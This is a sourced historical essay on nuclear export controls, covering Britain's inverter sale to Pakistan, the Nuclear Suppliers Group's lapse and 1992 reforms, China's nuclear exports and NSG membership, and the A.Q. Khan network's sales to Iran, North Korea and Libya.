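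The British government took seven more months to act. In July Frank Allaun, a Labour MP and anti-nuclear campaigner, asked about the TEAM sale in Parliament. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, answered that equipment "specially designed" for centrifuge plants now needed a licence (Hansard, 1978). That change brought British law into line with the trigger list, but it did not cover inverters that had other uses.

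The objections inside the government were practical. A letter in *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) warned that inverters had many industrial uses, that officials would need a lot of information about each buyer, and that several other countries made them. A British refusal might therefore only delay Pakistan. The foreign secretary, David Owen, decided in September that exporters would have to bear the burden. His officials chose not to ask Pakistan for a promise about how it would use the goods. David Hannay, head of the Foreign Office's energy department, expected Pakistan to deny any connection with a bomb, which would have forced Britain to approve the sale or call Pakistan a liar.

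The relevant type of inverter came under control on 9 November 1978, nearly two years after Harris's first warning. Ministers had already decided to refuse the licence for the Pakistani order. Officials proposed telling Pakistan that the measure was a general control, without mentioning their specific suspicions (*Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113*, 2023).

By then some of the goods had probably been shipped. A consignment from Emerson had left Tilbury docks for Pakistan in August, and the government described it as an ordinary power supply system unrelated to the contract (*Page 9 from FCO 372113*, 2023). Allaun told Parliament the following July that a third of the order had been shipped before the ban and that the rest was finished and still in the factory. Cecil Parkinson, the minister who replied, did not dispute this (Hansard, 1979). When asked why Allaun had earlier been told that the August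 shipment was irrelevant, Parkinson said he could not account for a decision by the previous government.

The first sale had also made the second refusal less useful. Pakistan already had similar inverters, engineers trained to maintain them and enough information to have an ordinary electronics firm make more, according to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023). A control in December 1976 might have kept Pakistan from getting the inverters, the training and the information.

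### A suppliers' group that had stopped meeting

An Emerson manager told the Guardian in October 1978 that Pakistan could easily buy inverters elsewhere: "There is nothing magic about it." On 26 October Britain began asking other governments to adopt matching controls. It started with five countries it believed made suitable inverters: the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. It then approached six others that might be able to make them.

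Britain had to do this country by country because the NSG had held its last full meeting in September 1977. France saw no prospect of agreement on changing the guidelines and feared another protest from developing countries. President Carter cared most about reprocessing and moved that discussion to an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the American official in charge of non-proliferation, told Stewart that the study had kicked the dispute over full-scope safeguards "into the long grass". Apart from one working group in 1978, the NSG did not meet again until 1991.

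Stewart argues that this gap delayed controls. Britain knew in 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods, but without a working forum it took several years to coordinate controls on even a few of them. This argument holds only partly for the inverters. The group met in full twice in 1977, after Harris's warning, but agreed no controls on such goods at either meeting. Britain had not yet controlled inverters itself. It also had reasons to avoid the group in 1978, because the Soviet Union was a member and British officials feared that Moscow would exploit the matter to draw Pakistan closer.

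The gap did more harm in later years, when some governments controlled particular goods and others did not. West Germany told the Americans in November 1978 that its controls were "more than adequate", but the National Security Archive (2011) points out that Pakistan had already made significant purchases there. American officials had to go back repeatedly to persuade West Germany to stop exports of inverters and other goods.

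By August 1981 the United States had sent about 300 formal protests and requests over sales to Pakistani buyers. Richard Williamson of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose report the Archive has published, thought the effort relatively successful on enrichment. It had stopped the supply of centrifuge rotors from Switzerland, for example. France also halted a sale of centrifuge bellows, but only after 1,000 had gone through. American officials could object only to sales they had discovered, so this method depended on intelligence about each deal.

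Britain tried to fill the gap in 1981 by proposing controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee, which was still meeting and had more members. But the treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared" made it hard for the committee to cover ordinary industrial goods.

Enforcement also weakened when Pakistan became an important partner against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The United States had cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 after discovering the enrichment programme, but later resumed the aid. In 1984 a Pakistani national stood trial in the United States for nuclear smuggling. An arms control official said the State Department may have influenced the outcome for fear of upsetting relations with Pakistan (Burr, 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*). By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, and Khan had obtained a Chinese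 bomb design. He was also reportedly ordering twice as many centrifuge parts as Pakistan needed, and he later sold some of them abroad.

### Iraq and the reforms of 1992

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that it had been trying to enrich uranium at sites it had never declared. Its purchasing methods resembled Pakistan's. Safeguards had missed these sites, but a government that hides a plant still has to equip it, and foreign suppliers may notice the orders.

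The Netherlands hosted the revived NSG's first meeting in The Hague on 5–7 March 1991, about a week after the Gulf War fighting ended and two months before inspectors began work in Iraq. Stewart identifies the discovery of Iraq's programme as the main reason the NSG revived, which doesn't quite fit these dates. Suspicions about Iraqi purchases, and the war itself, must have done more to get governments to meet than the inspectors' findings. Carlton Thorne, the American who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, said the war had helped suppliers reach early agreement on a problem they already knew about.

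By March 1991 France had also changed its position and was ready to accept full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. It joined the NPT in August 1992. The end of the Cold War had weakened its reasons for staying outside the treaty, and it wanted to promote disarmament in the Middle East. Several other suppliers, including the United States and Germany, already required full-scope safeguards under their own policies.

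At Warsaw in the spring of 1992 the group adopted three reforms:

- **Full-scope safeguards.** Members would require them for significant new nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for safety and for existing contracts.
- **A dual-use list.** Members agreed a separate list of industrial goods with nuclear uses, and separate guidelines for licensing them. A working group had drafted the arrangement in nine months.
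- **Information sharing.** Members would meet at least once a year and tell each other when they refused a licence.

Under the dual-use rules, unlike the trigger list, the exporting government has to judge the buyer and the stated use, because a factory buying a machine tool has no nuclear material for the IAEA to inspect. If the government sees an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a weapons programme, it should refuse. It then notifies other members of the refusal, because the buyer may otherwise take the same order to a competitor in a neighbouring country. Britain had sent such a warning by telegram in 1978. The new notices circulated slowly at first, and members moved towards a computerised system.

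The reforms left some old problems unsolved. Members still promised only "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. They also disagreed over whether all members were observing the new safeguards condition, notably when Russia agreed to supply India with a power reactor in 1994.

### Catch-all controls

Even a long control list leaves gaps, so catch-all controls require an exporter to seek a licence for unlisted goods if it knows or suspects that the buyer wants them for a weapons programme. Under many of these rules, the government can also require a licence for a particular sale by warning the exporter about it. Several Western governments adopted catch-all controls in the early 1990s, and the NSG added them to its guidelines in 2004.

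Such a catch-all control would have changed the Swindon case. Harris suspected in 1976 that the inverters were for centrifuges, so Emerson would have had to apply for a licence, and the government could have refused it without first amending the export order. Inverters for real textile mills could still have been exported without a licence, which would have avoided some of the burden that worried the Department of Trade.

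Catch-all rules depend on exporters to report their suspicions, though. Harris reported his even though he wanted the sale, and in 1980 Emerson told officials about another possible Pakistani order, despite having lost money on the Weargate contract (*Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980*, 2023). But a firm that believes the textile mill story has nothing to report, and one that only pretends to believe it is hard to prosecute. The rules also bind only exporters in countries that have adopted them, so a buyer can order through a trading company in a country that hasn't.

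## What did China supply before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004, and what changed afterwards?

For decades, China was a major nuclear exporter outside the suppliers' rules. It tested its first bomb in 1964 but joined the IAEA only in 1984, the NPT in 1992, the Zangger Committee in 1997 and the NSG in 2004. In the meantime, its state companies sold reactors, uranium, heavy water and centrifuge parts to buyers in Asia, Africa and South America. Much of the evidence comes from American intelligence, often leaked to newspapers, so it is stronger for some sales than for others.

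### The bomb design for Pakistan

In 1983 American intelligence agents learned that China had given Pakistan the complete design of a nuclear weapon that China had already tested. This account comes from *Bombs from Beijing* (1991), a report by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons exports. US experts built a model of the design, about the size of a football, and officials showed it to Pakistani diplomats to back up their complaints. The experts judged that the weapon would work every time, even with small manufacturing errors. American officials later confirmed that China had also supplied weapons-grade uranium. Press reports said it was enough for two bombs, but the quantity is less certain.

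American officials were more careful in public. James Woolsey, the CIA director, testified in 1993 only that China had "probably provided some nuclear weapons related assistance" before it joined the NPT. The Congressional Research Service's 1996 report *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which includes his testimony, describes the bomb design as a 25-kiloton implosion device. *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* (Yuan, 2002) lists a more basic weapon, about the size of the one used on Hiroshima. The transfer became harder to doubt in 2004, when American intelligence reportedly concluded that Khan had sold a Chinese bomb design to Libya. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2005) reports that Khan had reportedly given China centrifuge technology in exchange for the design.

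China had not joined the NPT, so the treaty did not prohibit the transfer. In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang said at a White House dinner that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. A few months later, American officials learned that Chinese scientists were still working at Kahuta, Pakistan's enrichment plant.

### Sales through a German broker

China also supplied Pakistan's rival, India, selling it at least 130 tons of heavy water between 1982 and 1987 through Alfred Hempel, a West German broker. The evidence for these sales is unusually good because German auditors examined Hempel's books. India's Madras-I reactor needed about 240 tons to start, and Indian plants had made no more than 180. The first 60 tons from China filled most or all of the gap. Other exporters would have required inspection of the reactor, according to the Wisconsin Project. Without inspections,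 India could use the reactor's plutonium as it wished.

Hempel also arranged sales of Chinese uranium and heavy water to Argentina, and of Chinese uranium to South Africa. When West German diplomats asked about the Argentine deal in 1981, a Chinese official replied that Hempel had guaranteed a buyer in West Germany. That guarantee may explain the first sale, but China kept shipping through Hempel for six more years while governments complained about him. French diplomats concluded that Beijing had no real policy and that each department was trying to earn foreign currency. The auditors also found that Hempel had bribed his Chinese partners with 6,500 marks in 1985.

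### The reactor in Algeria

In 1983 China secretly agreed to build a research reactor in Algeria, which had not joined the NPT. The Washington Times revealed the project in April 1991, citing American intelligence. China's foreign ministry first denied the report, then acknowledged the reactor on 30 April. It argued that China did not have to require safeguards because it had signed the agreement before joining the IAEA.

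The reactor's size and purpose were disputed. China and Algeria gave its maximum power as 15 megawatts, while some American analysts estimated up to 60 from its cooling towers. The Wisconsin Project calculated that even at 15 megawatts, the reactor could make about 4.5 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for roughly two crude bombs every three years. The group also noted that the reactor had an anti-aircraft battery nearby and no power lines, and saw no purpose for it except making weapons material.

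That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Algeria would also have needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and air defences do not prove that a site is military. Algeria promised inspections after the leak, accepted IAEA safeguards on the reactor in 1992 and joined the NPT in 1995. Woolsey told Congress in 1993 that the Chinese deal appeared consistent with the treaty.

### Iran and the 1997 promise

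Iran had joined the NPT, so China could lawfully sell it nuclear equipment under safeguards. China acknowledged in November 1991 that its companies had contracted to supply Iran with a small reactor and a calutron, a machine that separates isotopes with magnets. IAEA inspectors visited in February 1992 and found the calutron set up to separate zinc isotopes and unable to enrich uranium. Sceptics pointed out that Iraq had also started with a small calutron before building larger ones. The IAEA learned only in 2003 that China had supplied Iran with 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991.

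American officials worried more about two larger deals. In 1992 China agreed to build two 300-megawatt power reactors in Iran. It also planned to supply a plant near Isfahan for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The United States pressed China to stop, but in April 1995 China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, replied that no international law prohibited such cooperation. China suspended the reactor sale later that year, and by October 1997 it had cancelled both deals. The CIA verified the cancellations, according to Yuan. But a State Department official told Congress that Iran had already received a blueprint for the Isfahan plant.

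Just before a US-China summit in October 1997, Qian gave the American secretary of state a secret letter promising no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. The timing suggests that American pressure mattered, but the deals already had other problems. Iran had trouble paying, disagreed with China over designs and sites, and was turning to Russia for reactors.

Soon after the promise, in January 1998, the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a state company, was negotiating to sell Isfahan hundreds of tons of a chemical used to make uranium hexafluoride. The documents gave false information about the end user, according to press reports that Kan cites. China stopped the sale after the United States protested. In early 2001 the CIA dropped its statement that China appeared to be keeping the promise, and in 2003 the agency's director warned that Chinese firms might be backing away from it.

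### The ring magnets

The same company had already sold magnets to Pakistan's enrichment programme. American intelligence experts believed that Pakistan wanted them for the top bearings of its centrifuges. A centrifuge's cylinder spins so fast that an ordinary bearing at the top would cause too much friction, but ring magnets can hold the top in position without touching it.

The A.Q. Khan Research Laboratory at Kahuta, which was not under safeguards, bought about 5,000 ring magnets for a reported $70,000. They arrived in three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995. The Washington Times revealed the sale in February 1996, and the State Department confirmed in January 1997 that a "Chinese entity" had transferred a large number of ring magnets for Pakistan's enrichment programme. American officials disagreed about who in China had approved the sale.

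China had belonged to the NPT since 1992, so the magnet sale broke Article III.2 if the magnets counted as "especially designed or prepared" equipment, and Article I if the sale helped Pakistan make a bomb. Vice Foreign Minister Li Zhaoxing did not deny the sale but called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". China could argue that it belonged to neither of the groups that had defined such equipment. That defense would not have applied to Article I, which does not depend on a list.

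Two American laws, the Arms Export Control Act and the Export-Import Bank Act, also provided for sanctions. The Export-Import Bank, a government agency, helps finance American exports. In late February, Secretary of State Warren Christopher told it to suspend financing for business in China for a month while he gathered information.

The Clinton administration was divided. CIA director John Deutch and Defense Secretary William Perry thought Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale. Officials at the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the trade representative's office said there was no solid proof. Boeing and Westinghouse warned the White House that sanctions would hurt their business in China. Christopher also wanted Chinese support for talks on a Korean peace treaty, and relations were tense because China had test-fired missiles near Taiwan in March.

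On 10 May 1996 the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions. Chinese leaders had said they knew nothing of the sale, and the department found no evidence that their government had "willfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's weapons programme. The leaders may well have been unaware of a $70,000 order. The company is harder to excuse, since its customer was Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory. The company's parent, the China National Nuclear Corporation, answered directly to China's cabinet. The department considered only what the government had knowingly done, which let China avoid penalties for a sale by a company it owned.

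In return, China said publicly on 11 May that it "will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities." The statement did not mention magnets, and Chinese officials had reportedly refused American requests for broader public promises. It was still useful because it covered any help to an uninspected plant, whether or not the goods were on a list. But it did not require full-scope safeguards, meaning inspections at all of the buyer's nuclear sites, so China could go on building Pakistan an inspected reactor.

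That autumn newspapers reported a CIA finding that the company had also sold a special furnace and diagnostic equipment to uninspected Pakistani facilities. The State Department said it had not concluded that China had broken its May promise. Yuan dates this assistance to 1994–95, before the promise, but the CIA report described Chinese technicians preparing to install the equipment in September 1996. As late as 2003 the CIA could not rule out that Chinese companies were still in contact with Pakistan's weapons programme.

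### How China joined, step by step

China applied to join the IAEA in 1983, when it wanted American nuclear technology. When it joined, it promised to ask its customers to accept safeguards. China and the United States reached a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress barred exports under it until the president certified China's conduct. No president did so for twelve years, which gave Washington something to offer in later negotiations.

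China had long refused to sign the NPT because it considered the treaty unfair to developing countries. By 1991 it had several reasons to reconsider. Western governments had shunned China after the 1989 crackdown on protesters around Tiananmen Square, and the Algerian leak had added to their criticism. American politicians were debating whether to renew its favourable trade terms. France had announced it would sign the treaty, which would have left China the only recognised nuclear-weapon state outside it. Premier Li Peng said in August 1991 that China would sign "in principle", and it joined on 9 March 1992.

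On 31 December 1991, ten weeks before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China signed a $500 million contract to build a 300-megawatt power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. Germany and France had declined to sell Pakistan a reactor. Pakistan agreed to IAEA safeguards at Chashma but not at its other plants.

This contract influenced which export-control group China joined first. In 1995 American negotiators asked China to join either the Zangger Committee or the NSG, as one of the conditions for putting the 1985 agreement into effect. China joined the Zangger Committee in October 1997, and President Clinton certified its conduct three months later. John Wolf, the US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, later explained the choice at a House Committee on International Relations hearing, *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004). The NSG required full-scope safeguards,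 which Pakistan refused, while the Zangger Committee did not require them.

China had meanwhile adopted most of the NSG's technical rules without joining. Its 1997 export regulations used a list that matched the group's trigger list in substance. Dick Stratford, an American negotiator, suggested that China also copy the NSG's dual-use list, which the IAEA had already translated into Chinese. Chinese officials said they could not slavishly copy other people's work. They published their own list in 1998, and Wolf recalled that its entries matched the NSG's "right down to the indentations".

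American officials had less to offer when China decided to join the NSG itself. Members had been briefing China since 1997, and in 2002 Chinese officials asked how the group treated existing contracts. China applied on 26 January 2004. At the hearing, Wolf said membership would give China a place in the main group that sets rules for nuclear trade, but he would not speak for China's motives. Gary Ackerman, a Democratic congressman, complained that Washington should have asked China to help tighten Pakistan's export controls in return. Wolf thought membership didn't give the United States that much bargaining power. Lucas's *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* records that the group admitted China at its May 2004 meeting.

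### What did the grandfather clause cover?

On 5 May 2004, three weeks before it joined the NSG, China signed a contract to supply a second reactor at Chashma. The NSG's safeguards condition would have barred a member from making such a sale, but it exempted agreements signed before a country joined (known as grandfathering). Wolf told the House committee that the United States would prefer that no country supply Pakistan, but that the exemption applied.

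Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, feared that China would later justify more reactors as "follow on contracts". He wanted a written account of exactly what the Pakistani deal covered before China joined. Wolf said China had agreed to give the group details of the second reactor, although the guidelines did not require it to.

According to *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs, 2011), people present when China joined the group recalled that it had listed the goods it still owed Pakistan under an earlier cooperation agreement. They also recalled China saying that it did not intend to sell Pakistan any power reactors after the second one. But in March 2010, Hibbs saw two more Chashma reactors on a Chinese company's list of projects at a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing.

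Several governments asked China for an explanation at the group's 2010 meeting in New Zealand. Chinese officials replied vaguely that all their exports would follow the guidelines. Many attendees took this to mean that China considered the new reactors part of the old cooperation agreement. The United States rejected that interpretation.

The American position was stronger. If a general cooperation agreement could exempt every later contract, a new member could keep selling to an old customer indefinitely, and the safeguards condition would have little effect. China's 2004 statement, as Hibbs's sources remembered it, also contradicted its later position. But those sources were unnamed participants in a confidential meeting. The group had no court or other body to settle the question, and China went on to build both reactors.

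### How the exemption for India weakened the objections

The other suppliers created a problem for themselves in September 2008, when the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the full-scope safeguards condition. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows members to sell India trigger-list goods for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, and dual-use goods for peaceful purposes. India did not have to join the NPT or open its military plants to inspection.

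India and Pakistan had both built nuclear weapons outside the treaty. China had accepted the Indian exemption while telling the group that it favoured "non-discrimination", and Pakistan demanded the same trading rights as India. By 2010 the United States, Russia and France were preparing to sell reactors to India, so they could hardly object in principle to selling an inspected reactor to a country with uninspected weapons plants.

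Other members still had a good procedural objection. The group had exempted India by consensus, in return for commitments from India, but it had not exempted Pakistan. Khan had also run his network from Pakistan. Pressing the objection, however, risked a public quarrel with China over a rule the members had just relaxed for India. Hibbs thought the group was drifting towards a "don't-ask-don't-tell" policy. He and two colleagues proposed instead that the group set conditions for civilian nuclear trade that any country without full-scope safeguards could try to meet.

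### Did joining the group change China's conduct?

One view is that joining the group changed China's behavior. Before 2004, China had refused to make full-scope safeguards a condition of its exports. In its application, it promised to apply the group's guidelines and write the condition into Chinese law. Wolf expected membership to expose Chinese officials regularly to the views of some forty other governments, instead of only to American complaints. The 2010 meeting partly supports his expectation, because several members could question China together about a sale.

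The other view is that China joined after making the changes it was willing to make, and most of the evidence supports this. China had promised in 1996 not to help uninspected facilities, adopted the group's lists in 1997 and 1998, and cancelled its largest Iranian deals by the end of 1997. Yuan found in 2001 that China's sensitive exports had already narrowed to fewer countries and to mainly dual-use goods and components. The new safeguards condition mattered most for Pakistan, where China signed one reactor contract just before joining and built two more reactors afterwards.

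American pressure probably changed Chinese conduct, but mainly during the bargaining of the 1990s. China had come to see some proliferation as a threat to itself, especially in North Korea, and it cared about its reputation. It also wanted American reactor technology, which Washington could withhold until China's conduct changed. After China joined in 2004, the suppliers' group had no comparable reward to offer.

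The evidence is limited because secret sales may never come to light. Wolf told the House committee in 2004 that American officials no longer saw the nuclear exports that had worried them several years earlier, but he added that this did not prove the exports had stopped.

### The group in 2026

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) now has 48 member governments, compared with 39 in the Zangger Committee, according to an NSG presentation (2026). Much of the group's recent work is technical. In 2025, members changed the temperature range at which they control turboexpanders, machines that cool gas. In *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, Tropepi (2026) reported on behalf of the group's Argentine chair that a five-year review of the rules on enrichment exports ended in 2024 without changes.

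India is still outside the group, so it can buy from members under the 2008 exemption but has no say in their rules. It applied to join in 2016, and Pakistan applied soon afterwards, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research institute. All existing members had signed the NPT. That June they reached no decision on India and agreed only to keep discussing how countries outside the treaty might take part, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016).

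China wants India to sign the NPT, which India has always refused to do. Switzerland and Austria have also had doubts, according to *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary in The News International. India is still seeking support, and when Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited in June 2026, Slovakia restated its "constructive approach" to India's membership bid, according to the India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. Because the group decides by consensus, China can block India on its own, and India could block Pakistan if it were admitted first.

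## What did the A.Q. Khan network sell to Iran, North Korea and Libya?

From the late 1980s until 2003, A.Q. Khan and a circle of middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They supplied used machines, new parts and drawings, and gave Libya documents on how to build a bomb. Pakistan belonged to neither the NPT nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Most of the evidence comes from IAEA inspectors, one of Khan's partners who talked to the Malaysian police, and Khan himself, and their accounts differ on several points.

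### From buying to selling

Khan's laboratory at Kahuta started with the P-1, a centrifuge with an aluminium rotor (the cylinder that spins). It then moved to the P-2, whose rotor is made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, and can spin about twice as fast. The change left Khan with P-1 parts he no longer needed. Laufer thinks Western intelligence services missed the start of his export business because they assumed he was still buying only for Pakistan.

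Khan could also draw on experienced suppliers. Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* describes how the channels he had used to buy nuclear technology slowly became channels for selling it. Some of the middlemen had known him in the Netherlands. Gotthard Lerch had worked for a German company that made vacuum equipment, and Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s.

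Khan's main partner was Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. Tahir took over his family's company in 1985 and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to the Kahuta laboratory, where he met Khan and the European middlemen. This account comes from a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), whose officers investigated Tahir. Tahir described a loose network with no head or deputy head, but he had an interest in saying so because he was widely seen as Khan's deputy. Dubai was convenient because Khan had the use of an apartment there, customers could bring cash, and the middlemen could store goods and load them onto other ships.

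The surplus parts don't fully explain why Khan began selling. Laufer dates the surplus to the mid-1980s, and Khan may have been looking for customers before he had much to spare. In January 1984 he met a senior Libyan official and offered him centrifuge technology, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Libya turned him down because it lacked the trained people. Inspectors learned of these early contacts only in 2007, when members of the network told them.

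From 1987, Khan's laboratory published technical papers on centrifuges, including details that the United States and Europe would normally classify. Jim Walsh of Harvard says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005) that it later printed colour brochures for arms fairs and reportedly offered customers technical help around the clock.

Some potential customers refused the network's offers. In 1995, inspectors in Iraq found a memo about an apparent offer from Khan in late 1990. The offer included a bomb design and European materials, which would be routed through a company he owned in Dubai. The Iraqis seem to have suspected a trap. The inspectors never established whether the memo was authentic.

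### Iran

Few suppliers would sell Iran nuclear technology, although Iran belonged to the NPT. Iranian officials told inspectors that they had decided in the mid-1980s to buy enrichment technology on the black market. In February 1987 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister about the plan and asked for it to be treated "fully confidentially". The prime minister endorsed it five days later, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007).

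An intermediary made Iran an offer that year on a single handwritten page. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) lists what was on it:

- a disassembled centrifuge, with drawings and manufacturing specifications
- drawings and calculations for a complete plant
- materials for 2,000 centrifuges
- vacuum, electrical and workshop equipment
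- the means to turn uranium gas back into metal and cast it

Iran said it took only the drawings and some parts from one or two centrifuges. It bought several other items in the network's offer directly from other suppliers, so the offer may have been useful as a shopping list. The network also gave Iran 15 pages on making uranium metal and shaping it into hemispheres, which might be used as the two halves of a bomb core. Iran said it had not asked for these pages.

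Laufer cites reported prices for the 1987 package ranging from tens of millions to hundreds of millions of dollars. That range is too wide to be much help, especially as Iran says it declined most of the package.

Iran's second purchase followed an offer in 1993. Iranian officials said the network had approached an Iranian company unprompted. The IAEA could not confirm this. Tahir told the Malaysian police that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuge units from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir transferred them in Dubai to a ship owned by an Iranian company. An Iranian paid about $3 million in United Arab Emirates dirhams, delivered to Khan's apartment in two briefcases.

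The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods that Iran received between 1994 and 1996. Libya had agreed to buy centrifuge technology in 1991, but a United Nations embargo the next year disrupted the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Tahir's account could still be correct, because Khan could have combined used machines from Kahuta with the Libyan stock. But Tahir's $3 million may have covered only part of what Iran bought. The Pakistani government maintained that shipments to Iran had ended in 1991, but Iran's own shipping documents show deliveries in 1994 and 1995.

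Many of the parts were of poor quality. Iranian officials met the middlemen up to ten times between 1996 and 1999, mainly to complain about them and ask technical questions. At a 1996 meeting in Dubai, the network compensated the Iranians with a full set of general P-2 drawings. Both Iran and key members of the network confirmed this to the IAEA in 2007. In 2005, Iran had told the agency that it never discussed the P-2 design in this period.

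Laufer's 2005 chronology also lists P-2 components among the items Iran received, and treats Tahir's $3 million as payment for them. The police account mentions only "used centrifuge units". By 2007 the IAEA had found no credible evidence that P-2 machines or parts had reached Iran in those years, so the network probably sold Iran only drawings of the P-2.

### North Korea

The sales to North Korea are the hardest to document, because inspectors have not been able to examine North Korea's records as they did Libya's. Pakistan and North Korea began cooperating on missiles in 1992. Khan's laboratory developed the Ghauri missile from a North Korean design, and Khan visited North Korea at least 13 times. Laufer puts the first nuclear transfers at around 1997 but calls the date highly uncertain.

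Khan is believed to have supplied about two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment around 2000, according to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI. Laufer also lists drawings, technical data and depleted uranium hexafluoride as likely goods. The German broadcaster DW reported that Khan admitted to supplying centrifuges and drawings. Pakistan says the transfers stopped in 2001, but according to other accounts they continued until 2003.

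North Korea may have paid for nuclear technology with missiles. Pakistan was short of foreign currency in 1996, and barter would have spared it a large bill. In the summer of 2001 American satellites photographed workers near Pyongyang loading missile parts onto a Pakistani cargo plane. Intelligence analysts assumed the parts were payment for nuclear technology. The photographs are good evidence that Pakistan was getting missile parts, but they don't show what it gave in return.

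Khan later gave the British journalist Simon Henderson a letter dated 1998 and apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, a secretary of North Korea's ruling party. The letter describes bribes of $3 million to one senior Pakistani officer and half a million dollars and some jewellery to another. Its writer also asks Pakistan to hand over "the agreed documents, components, etc." so that a plane delivering missile components to Pakistan could take them back to North Korea.

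The officers named were General Jehangir Karamat, a former army chief, and Lieutenant-General Zulfiqar Khan. Karamat said the letter was untrue and Zulfiqar Khan called it "a fabrication", according to The Hindu. Henderson could not verify it. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) judged it authentic, partly because some details undermined excuses that A.Q. Khan had been making. This argument is reasonable, because he had little reason to forge evidence against his own story, but it isn't proof. If the letter is genuine, North Korea paid bribes as well as trading missile parts.

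North Korea also looked for materials elsewhere. Khan told Henderson that in 1997 a North Korean official named Kang was involved in an attempt to buy maraging steel, the material used for P-2 rotors, from Russia.

### Libya

Libya bought far more than the other two. Its officials resumed talks with Khan in 1989 and received some design documents and components in January 1991, but no complete centrifuge. They thought they had overpaid for the information. According to the IAEA, Libya renewed contact in 1995, after the embargo interrupted that deal. Tahir said the Libyans first approached Khan in 1997 and described a meeting in Istanbul that year. The IAEA's dates are more reliable because the agency could compare statements from Libyan officials and several network members with shipping records. Tahir may not have known about the earlier talks.

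The details of the deliveries below come from the IAEA's 2008 report and its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004). In Libya the P-1 and P-2 were known as the L-1 and L-2.

| Date | What reached Libya |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and parts for about 200 more |
| September 2000 | Two L-2 centrifuges and two small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride |
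| February 2001 | One large cylinder of uranium hexafluoride |
| Late 2001 | A precision machine workshop to support the centrifuge programme |
| Late 2001 or early 2002 | Documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon |
| From December 2002 | Large quantities of L-2 parts, but no rotors |

The L-2 parts were for an enrichment plant. After receiving the two sample machines, Libya ordered 5,000 more, then doubled the order to 10,000. Each centrifuge had about 100 parts, so the network had to find or make roughly a million, as well as pipes, vacuum equipment and electrical drives. Firms in several countries made these components. None of the new machines could enrich uranium, however, because they lacked rotors.

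Libya also asked for 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride and received about two. Tahir said Khan had told him around 2001 that a Pakistani aircraft had taken uranium to Libya. The Malaysian police described that uranium as enriched, but laboratory tests found depleted uranium in one small cylinder and natural uranium in the other two, according to a second IAEA report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004), issued that August.

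The origin of the gas is uncertain. Evidence that emerged in 2004 pointed to North Korea, and RUSI's commentary treats North Korea as the source, which would mean that one of Khan's customers had supplied another. Investigators also suspected Pakistan. The IAEA compared the impurities in the gas with its historical data but had found no match by 2008.

The weapon design documents reached Libya in plastic bags from an Islamabad dry cleaner, the New York Times reported. The design was probably Chinese. Libyan officials said they had done nothing with it and had not checked whether it was credible. This surprised the IAEA because Libya was spending so much on enrichment, but its inspectors found no sign of weapons work.

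Estimates of the total price differ by a factor of two. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, later wrote that the CIA had believed Khan charged Libya $100 million. When the Americans mentioned this figure, the Libyans replied, "We thought the price was $200 million!" Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments, but the agency's 2008 report does not give a total.

### Drawings, training and files

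Officials could count and remove Libya's equipment, but they could not remove what its engineers had learned. Between January and March 2004, they shipped the centrifuges, parts and sensitive equipment to the United States. A container missed in an earlier seizure at sea reached Libya that March, and Libya reported it and sent it on. The engineers had learned less than the amount of equipment might suggest. Foreign experts had trained them on several continents in welding, gas handling, quality control and heat-treating metals, but Libya said the training included no practice in assembling or running centrifuges.

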